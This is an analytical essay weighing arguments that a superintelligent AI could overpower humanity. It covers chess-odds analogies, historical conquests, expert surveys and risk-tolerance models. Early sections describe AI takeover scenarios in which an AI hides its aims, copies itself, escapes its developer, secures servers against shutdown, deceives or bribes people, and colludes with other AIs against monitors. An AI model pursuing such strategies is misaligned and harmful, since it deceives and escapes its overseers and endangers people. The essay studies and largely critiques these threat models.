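2. The AI becomes better at this work than they are and improves itself rapidly.
3. It hides its aims while it copies itself, gathers resources and prepares a plan.
4. It acts openly once nobody can stop it, for example with weapons that it has developed in secret.

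Bostrom thought that six abilities would be especially useful for overpowering human civilisation: improving AI, planning, persuading people, hacking, developing technology and making money. An AI with only some of these abilities might use them to acquire the rest. For instance, an AI that was very good at hacking could steal enough computing power to improve its planning.

The plan works best if one AI gets far ahead of all the others, which depends on how fast AI progresses. If capability doubles every four months, a project with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2.8. If it doubles every week, the same project is ahead by a factor of 67 million. Bostrom expected that if the rise to superintelligence took only days or weeks, one project would probably complete it before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. If Ord is right that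 each round of improvement takes some minimum time, the largest leads are less likely.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have both the motive and the ability to overpower humanity. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI does well in training, rather than writing down its goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce strange preferences that nobody chose. Evolution similarly gave us a taste for energy-rich food, which we now satisfy with sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with strange preferences would rather use the Earth's matter and energy for its own goals than to keep people alive.

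The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, makes money online and recruits human helpers. It then releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give AI more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present this as a forecast. They think a real superintelligence would use methods we could not anticipate, as the Aztecs could not have anticipated guns.

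Nobody can rule out methods that nobody has thought of, but even an unknown weapon needs materials and a place to build it. In the story, people supply much of what Sable needs. The case that an AI could overpower civilisation is therefore stronger if it can persuade or deceive people into helping.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than we are. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that someone develops an AI around 2036 that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, the computers that trained this one could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of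 the world's working-age population.

The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, so their number might soon reach billions. If they turned against us, we could try to switch off their computers. Karnofsky expects they would prepare for this by finding somewhere safe to operate. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could develop weapons and break into other computer systems.

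Cold Takes sets motive aside and assumes that the copies would cooperate to overthrow us. Its argument depends heavily on this assumption. A few hundred million skilled people who wanted to take over the world would be extremely dangerous, but no group of that size has kept a common plan secret. Copies of one AI might do better, because they would start with the same goals and could exchange information very quickly. But they would also have to keep the plan secret from the people who run, study and modify them.

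The economist Noah Smith asks what today's systems lack. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he bets that current AI could take control of the Earth if it had three more things:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory
- highly capable robots
- full automation of everything needed to produce more AI

Smith admits he might be wrong, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. He points out that humans took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better short-term memories and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart. An AI could similarly defeat us while still worse than us at some tasks.

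Smith is probably right that an AI need not be better at everything, but his three additions are enormous. The third alone covers mines, power stations, chip factories and the machines that make the chips. An AI that destroyed civilisation before it could run them all would soon run out of electricity or spare parts. This gives people some leverage, and Smith suggests we could protect ourselves by restricting any one of the three.

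Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told CBS News that if companies race without limits to build billions of superintelligent robots, the chance that we lose control in the next few decades is well above 50%. This estimate is much less surprising than the same figure would be for a program in a data centre, because he assumes that we have already built the robots.

### How large a handicap can skill overcome?

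An AI that turned against us early would begin with fewer resources than its opponents. Chess gives us a way to measure how far skill can make up for this disadvantage, because the stronger player can start with some pieces missing. Each side normally starts with 39 points of material, counting a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and said that the details hardly matter because the amateur will lose. In response, titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games between titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, and Stockfish, a chess program rated about 3550, with various pieces removed. Their ratings imply that titotal would win one normal game in 1.3 million.

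With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten against Stockfish, and with two extra bishops the contest was about even. The extra queen gave titotal 30% more material, and exchanging pieces of equal value increased the advantage, since 27 points against 18 is a lead of 50%. So a fairly small change in resources eliminated a million-to-one gap in skill. An extra rook helped much less, and titotal needed about 50 games to get one win.

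But Stockfish is not designed to play from behind. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to do this. It avoids equal exchanges when it has less material, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). The results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, come from Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the program on his home computers. The others come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

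| The program gives up | Human side | Speed | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes each | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, nine of them with master titles | 90 minutes each | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
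| A queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Match drawn |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in a public challenge with those odds, and several other grandmasters failed. In Jerusalem the program spent a few minutes on each game, while its opponents had an hour and a half and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Everyone who won there had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

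These results make titotal's victories look less reassuring. A person would need to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against the Leela version that gives up a queen. An amateur who easily beats Stockfish with an extra queen would therefore probably lose, with the same advantage, to a program trained to exploit human mistakes.

Thinking time mattered almost as much as the number of pieces. Playing blitz without one rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50, the program won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games with the same handicap, a player rated only about 2400 would break even. Without the handicap, the odds against that player beating a program rated 3550 would be about 750 to 1.

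We don't know what the equivalent handicap would be in a real conflict. An AI in a single data centre, with every army in the world against it, would be much worse off than a chess player without a queen. titotal points out that intelligence is little help against a missile already heading for the AI's servers. But an AI could improve its position in ways a chess player can't, such as by capturing factories, inventing weapons or bribing people on the other side. It could also choose when to begin, and might wait until its handicap was small. People would then have to discover its plans in advance, which would again depend on whether they could outthink it.

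### The Spanish conquests

Small groups have sometimes overcome much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec empire, which ruled millions of people, had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although the emperor had an army of tens of thousands nearby. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses both conquests to argue that an AI might need only a modest advantage. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had steel, horses and guns, and they knew from earlier conquests what tended to work.

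They also had a lot of help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox, which the Europeans had brought, then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, mostly from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother was ending, and he too found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule.

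Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized several important ports and took control of sea routes around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515. Disease gave him no comparable advantage. But he didn't conquer the large states inland, which suggests that disease may have been needed for conquests on the scale of Mexico. Successful expeditions are also more likely to be remembered than failed ones. In 1528 about 300 men under Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with similar weapons, and only four survived.

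Proponents can reasonably answer that an AI could find the same kinds of help. It could recruit people who hated their government or wanted money, as Karnofsky expects, and it might design a disease. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés to defeat their enemies, and a government might make a similar mistake with an AI. But these possibilities depend on how divided we are and how well we are defended against disease, and we can do something about both. The precedents therefore support the claim that an attacker with a modest advantage can win, but they make it doubtful that the advantage would be enough by itself.

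### Intelligence is not the same as power

Katja Grace objects more generally in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the usual argument compares an AI with an individual person, when humanity's power comes from many people sharing knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI could therefore surpass one person without surpassing humanity as a whole. Intelligence is also only one of the things that help someone gain power, and the most powerful people in the world are not usually the most intelligent. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help, and a new AI might have few of these.

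Grace also suggests that AI agents should be compared with people who use AI tools. If a company can get nearly the same results from a tool that has no goals of its own, an independent agent's intelligence gives it little advantage over the company. Some tasks may also leave little room to improve on human ability, as with Luuk's limit on how much choosing better experiments can speed up research.

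These points are strongest against a single AI only slightly more capable than us, and weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which would have knowledge and institutions of their own. An AI could also acquire some of the things on Grace's list. It might earn money quickly, and it could build a reputation for honesty by behaving well for years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but technology has given them far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it more useful to limit what AI systems are allowed to do than to worry about how intelligent they become. For example, a company could give each system only the permissions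 its task requires and monitor how it uses them.

This distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring if an intelligent system can obtain permissions that nobody gave it, for example by hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. The results show that AI can sometimes carry out a whole attack of this kind. But ten runs are too few to show how much of the increase was real, and breaking into one simulated network is far from defeating a government.

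An AI could also gain access by persuading someone who has it to share it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

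That counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. Most people who give to charity are glad they did, despite the expense, whereas few would be glad to have helped an AI seize power. An engineer who guards a power station also has training, colleagues and rules that a potential donor does not. But an AI would need only a few of the many people with useful access to give in, and it could try all of them at once.

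### An opponent with AI of its own

In most of these comparisons, a superintelligence faces people with no comparable machines. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, governments and companies would probably have many slightly weaker systems, which could search for security flaws, watch for suspicious behaviour and help to plan a defence. titotal suggests that an AI under human control, backed by most of the world's resources, might defeat a more intelligent one outside human control. The chess results make this plausible if the difference in skill is not too large.

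Karnofsky answers that the defending systems might not be on our side. If AIs in general had different goals from ours and were willing to cooperate with each other, a balance between companies or countries would not protect us, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. The defending systems would also have access to the networks and weapons that an attacker wanted.

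The AIs might not help each other. If one wanted to count sand and another to make paperclips, they would be rivals for the same resources, but they might still make a deal. Bostrom notes that if agents could inspect each other's goals, an agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let the others verify this. People cannot prove their good faith this way, so AIs might find it easier to trust each other than to trust us. But people could also offer them something, such as legal rights or a share of future wealth, and an AI that expected to lose a war might prefer that to fighting.

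A participant in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that even if the first AGI is safe, every later one must be safe too, or the earlier ones must be able to stop it. Their ability to do so would depend partly on whether attack is easier than defence. An attacker may need only one flaw in a network, while a defender has to find them all. If a network has 20 flaws and a defending AI has a 95% chance of finding each, it will find all of them only 36% of the time. However, the defender can look first, and can limit the damage from any flaw it misses.

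How much protection many AIs provide also depends on how different they are from each other. Suppose ten systems watch for a plot, and each has a 50% chance of noticing and reporting it. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.9%. If all ten are copies of the same model, with the same blind spots or the same reason to stay silent, the chance may be no better than 50%.

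## Are utopia and catastrophe the only likely outcomes?

The argument concludes that a superintelligence would almost certainly bring either utopia or catastrophe. Proponents give three main reasons: a powerful enough species ends up either extinct or permanently safe, a slightly wrong goal ruins nearly everything, and whichever goals prevail will do so permanently. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that this "all or nothing" view is common among people who expect superintelligence, and argue against it.

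### The balance beam

In his Wait But Why essay, Urban compares a species' existence to walking a balance beam, with extinction on one side and permanent survival on the other. So far, 99.9% of all species have fallen off on the extinction side. He thinks superintelligence would make it possible for the first time to land on the other side.

Simple arithmetic supports this picture over very long periods. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. If the risk stays above any fixed positive level, humanity will eventually die out, so it could survive indefinitely only if the risk kept falling fast enough. For example, if the risk began at 10% a century and halved every century, humanity's chance of surviving forever would be about 81%.

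But this only shows that a species either dies out or doesn't, not how well the survivors live. A world in which a cruel dictatorship lasted forever would be on the same side of the beam as a paradise. The arithmetic doesn't show when we would fall either, and 1,000 centuries is a long time. To expect a fall soon, Urban has to assume that superintelligence would have enormous power over the world.

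### Nearly right goals

Yudkowsky's argument is about the quality of the future as well as its length. *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that human values have many parts, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. In his best-known example, a mind with all our values except boredom, the desire for novelty, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He has compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

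A small example shows when this happens. A city has 100 plots of land to divide between houses and parks, and the welfare of its residents is the square root of houses times parks. They therefore do best with 50 of each. Three AIs divide the land according to different goals:

| The AI's goal | Houses | Parks | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the residents want | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Houses and parks, with nine times as much weight on houses | 90 | 10 | 30 |
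| Houses only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that leaves parks out of its goal ruins the city, but one that gives them too little weight still achieves 60% of the best possible result. If the city had a million times as much land, the best possible score would be 50 million, the AI that gives parks too little weight would score 30 million, and the AI that leaves them out would score 0. More power therefore doesn't turn a badly weighted goal into a disaster, and the residents would be vastly better off than before.

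Even leaving out something people value is catastrophic only if nothing else can replace it. If welfare were the square root of houses plus the square root of parks, the city with no parks would still achieve 71% of the best result. Yudkowsky thinks some human values are irreplaceable. This is plausible for consciousness, since a universe full of machines that felt nothing would have nobody in it to enjoy anything, but it is less plausible for most of the other things people care about.

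Katja Grace doubts that AI would leave out anything so important. She points out that human faces are complicated too, yet programs learned to generate pictures of them without leaving out the nose. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that these programs produce typical faces, and that a program searching for the most face-like picture possible often produces something grotesque. His argument is therefore strongest for an AI that pursues its goal to the extreme, since one that settles for results people would recognise as good has less opportunity to exploit a flaw in its goal.

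### Lock-in

Human governments don't last forever, because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them and officials change their minds. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced that yearly risk to one in a million, the government would have about the same chance of lasting a million years.

An AI might manage this because software can make exact copies of itself and check them for errors. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers it plausible that AI smarter than humans would be better than we are at preserving itself and its goals. People could also use AI to enforce their own values long after they die.

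This is a good reason to think superintelligence could make an outcome permanent, but a permanent outcome need not be extreme. An AI that favoured houses could keep the city at 60% of its best for a million years. Lock-in supports the two-outcome claim only if something else has already brought the world to utopia or catastrophe.

Some proponents would call such a future a catastrophe anyway. Bostrom has long defined existential risks to include outcomes that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, as well as extinction. If superintelligence could have given us a much better world, a comfortable but stagnant one might count as a disaster. A broad enough definition leaves few middle outcomes, but it also makes the claim much less alarming, because "catastrophe" then includes pleasant futures that most people would be relieved to get.

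### How greater power could remove the middle

A toy model, which is the author's own and not a forecast, shows what the two-outcome claim needs. Let the value of an outcome be:

value = a × E

Here *a* is how well the AI's aims fit ours, from −1 for completely opposed to 1 for a perfect fit, with every value in between equally likely. *E* is the size of the AI's effects on the world. An outcome between −1 and 1 counts as ordinary, about as important as the arrival of the internet. The chance of an ordinary outcome is then 1/*E*.

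If the cognitive gap is a million, E is a million when effects grow in proportion to the gap, but only 6 when they grow as its base-10 logarithm. The last row of the table assumes a limit on how good or bad the world can get, set at 100 and −100 in the model.

| | Effects grow with the gap | Effects grow with its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effects (E) | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| Chance of an ordinary outcome | One in a million | One in six |
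| Chance of reaching either limit | 99.99% | 0 |

The same gap in ability therefore leads almost always to extreme outcomes in one case and never in the other. Reality is probably somewhere in between. Waiting for experiments can reduce a million-fold gain in thinking speed to a tenfold gain in progress, but new weapons or a hostile takeover could have effects far larger than 6 on this scale.

The model also assumes that *a* is rarely close to zero. If E is a million, an outcome is ordinary only if *a* is within a millionth of zero. Even if the AI's aims are usually nearly neutral, so that *a* follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance of an ordinary outcome is only about one in 12,500. But if there is a 20% chance that developers build an AI that leaves most human affairs alone, the chance of an ordinary outcome is at least 20%, however powerful the AI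 is. A proponent could answer that this AI would also have to stop anyone else from building a less restrained one.

Having many AIs makes an ordinary outcome likely only if their effects are modest. Suppose that 100 equally powerful AIs have unrelated aims, and the outcome depends on the average. If E is 6, the outcome is ordinary more than 99% of the time, but if E is a million, the aims almost never cancel closely enough to make it ordinary.

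The model does not fit well with Yudkowsky's argument. If E is a million, an AI whose *a* is only 0.001 takes the world to the upper limit, so even a barely friendly AI creates a utopia. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI whose values were 90% right might still create nothing of worth. On his view, nearly all outcomes would be catastrophes, and utopia would require getting the AI's values almost exactly right. Middle outcomes might be rare either because a superintelligence is so powerful or because value is fragile, but these two reasons imply very different odds of a good outcome.

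### Futures between the extremes

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect its effects to take decades because companies, workers and governments need time to adapt. Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI may matter no more than the internet or smartphones did. An article in the online magazine Persuasion also compares AI with earlier technologies, such as railways and nuclear energy. It argues that self-improvement will level off, as nearly all real processes do, and that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. For example, AI that could design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine. But one laboratory can release a virus in a day, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

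The two-outcome claim concerns machines far more powerful than any Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so it could be true even if they are right that AI is a normal technology. They mainly dispute the earlier steps of the argument. To challenge the two-outcome claim itself, we need middle outcomes that are possible even if AI does become immensely powerful.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe one route to such an outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did that work, both would have less reason to look after us. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning about social systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". This could happen without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments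 could hand decisions over to AI one at a time, each for a good reason.

If AI made a country ten times as rich while cutting workers' share of its income from 60% to 6%, workers would earn as much as before but have far less economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues think such a process could end in a permanent catastrophe, possibly extinction. It might also stop earlier, with people living comfortably but having little say. Much would depend on whether voters secured a share of the income from AI while they still had the power to do so.

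Power could also pass to a small group of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger separate from AI takeover. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, but a ruler with an army of obedient machines wouldn't need them. If the AI were perfectly aligned with its owner, everyone else's quality of life would depend on what the owner wanted. An indifferent ruler might let people become rich while denying them any political power. To make such a takeover less likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many groups.

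They expect humanity to face several such problems at about the same time, including new weapons and the question of whether digital minds deserve rights. Technology would speed up much more than human decision-making. They compare this to living through a century of normal progress while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

When several things can go wrong separately, mixed results become likely. If humanity faces five unrelated problems and has an 80% chance of handling each one well, it has a 33% chance of handling them all well and a 0.03% chance of failing at all five. In the other 67% of cases, some go well and some badly. The problems may be related, though, and proponents of the two-outcome claim expect a superintelligence with good aims to solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some problems will arrive before superintelligence does, and that others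 need to be settled while power is still spread widely. For example, people with equal power today might agree to share it, but someone who had already won power over the others would have little reason to.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may bring a series of great changes instead of a single sudden one. People might then be able to correct some mistakes before the next change, a possibility that the comparison to falling off a beam leaves out.

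### Good futures and terrible ones

MacAskill argues in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, that a future could seem wonderful and still be far worse than the best one available. Everyone might be free, healthy and rich, for example, while their society mistreated billions of conscious machines without realising that they could suffer. To show what this would mean for our priorities, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would then get a future only 10% as good as the best. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, whereas making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%.

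The numbers are made up, and MacAskill's case depends on how much better the best future is than a merely good one. Someone who thinks a world of free, happy and healthy people is already close to the best might put its value at 95% of the best, and preventing extinction would then matter far more. But both views allow for good outcomes that fall short of utopia.

There are also outcomes worse than extinction. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* warns that some AI futures could contain large amounts of suffering. For instance, an AI might run experiments on simulated minds that can feel pain, or torture such minds to threaten a rival that cares about them. These futures would be further kinds of catastrophe, not outcomes between catastrophe and utopia.

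A closer fit with our values may not always be better. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have little reason to keep conscious beings around. One that had learned to value human life but not human happiness might keep billions of people alive in misery. A near miss could therefore be worse than a complete miss. The toy model leaves out this possibility because its outcomes always improve as *a* rises.

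### What AI researchers expect

Urban supported his view that the outcome would probably be utopia or catastrophe with a 2013 survey of AI experts by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the experts, on average, gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would be good or extremely good for humanity, a 31% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad, and only a 17% chance that it would be roughly neutral. Urban concluded that they were pretty sure AI would be a huge deal. But the 52% includes outcomes that are merely good, and the 31% includes outcomes that are merely bad, so the low figure for neutral does not mean that the experts expected an extreme.

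The *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* reports the answers separately. It asked 2,704 researchers about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Effect on humanity | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
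| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The average researcher therefore gave 68% to the three middle outcomes and 32% to the two extremes. This is evidence that most AI researchers do not accept the two-outcome claim about machines that outperform people at every task, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. If half the futures with such machines soon led to a superintelligence, and all the extreme outcomes happened in that half, the extremes would make up 64% of the futures with superintelligence. The same answers would then support the claim fairly well.

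Researchers have since become more worried about the worst outcomes. AI Impacts surveyed them again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. They answered before nearly all of AI's recent progress in mathematics, so their views may have changed again.

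Individual answers varied widely around these averages. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the 1,321 answers to the 2023 version of the question about extinction or loss of power. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and their estimates were much closer together. The models' agreement is probably not independent evidence, because they had learned from human writing, including published surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

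The wording of a question matters too. In 2023, researchers gave an average chance of 9% to an "extremely bad" effect and 16.2% to extinction or a severe loss of human power. The groups who answered the two questions were not identical, but the difference may also mean that some researchers consider a loss of human power possible without thinking it would be extremely bad.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations to the 2024 survey led to a response, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust its methods are. But even a perfect sample of AI researchers could be wrong about AI's effects on society, because expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting them.

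People inside the companies can be much more pessimistic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with 12 current and former employees, including Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. The interviewers acknowledge that the group is not representative. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what long-term effect they expected AI to have. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected it to be very good or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

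### How much risk is worth taking?

If the two-outcome claim is right, AI will either make us very rich or kill us all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached.

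In Jones's model, people should keep using AI as long as an extra year's growth is worth more than the life it puts at risk. Each year of AI adds 10% to income and carries a 1% risk of losing everything, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly spending. Jones assumes that it starts at about six times, and it eventually reaches ten because people have more to lose and less need for extra money as they get richer.

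How soon they reach it depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The first two results in each row of this table come from Jones's example. The last column shows the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking for a million-fold rise in income, calculated under the same assumptions.

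| γ | Years before stopping | Total risk of extinction by then | Largest risk worth taking for a million-fold income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 7.7% |

When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. If people are at 6 on the scale today, no amount of money could take them above 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of losing all their wellbeing to become richer. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling, so enough money would justify almost any risk.

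The median researcher's estimate of 10% is below the largest acceptable risk when γ is 2 and above it when γ is 3. So two people could agree about the danger and the million-fold gain but disagree about whether to build the machine. Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3, but nobody has evidence about how much people would enjoy an income a million times larger than today's.

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also lengthen their lives. Extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, and they can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. If every year is equally good, someone who expects to live 40 more years without AI, and could live 80 more with it, breaks even at a 50% chance of dying now.

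That calculation ignores everyone born later. Suppose that slower research would find the same treatment in time for the next generation, and that ten more generations of equal size would each live for 160 years. If we waited, each person alive today would lose 40 years. Extinction would also eliminate 1,600 years of life among later generations for each person alive today. The largest acceptable risk of extinction would then be about 2.4%.

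Jones's model has no middle outcomes, and adding one changes how much risk is worth taking. With γ at 2 and a 50% chance that a small group will keep all the new wealth if we survive, most people can expect only half the gain. The largest risk worth taking for a million-fold rise in income then falls from 14% to about 8%.
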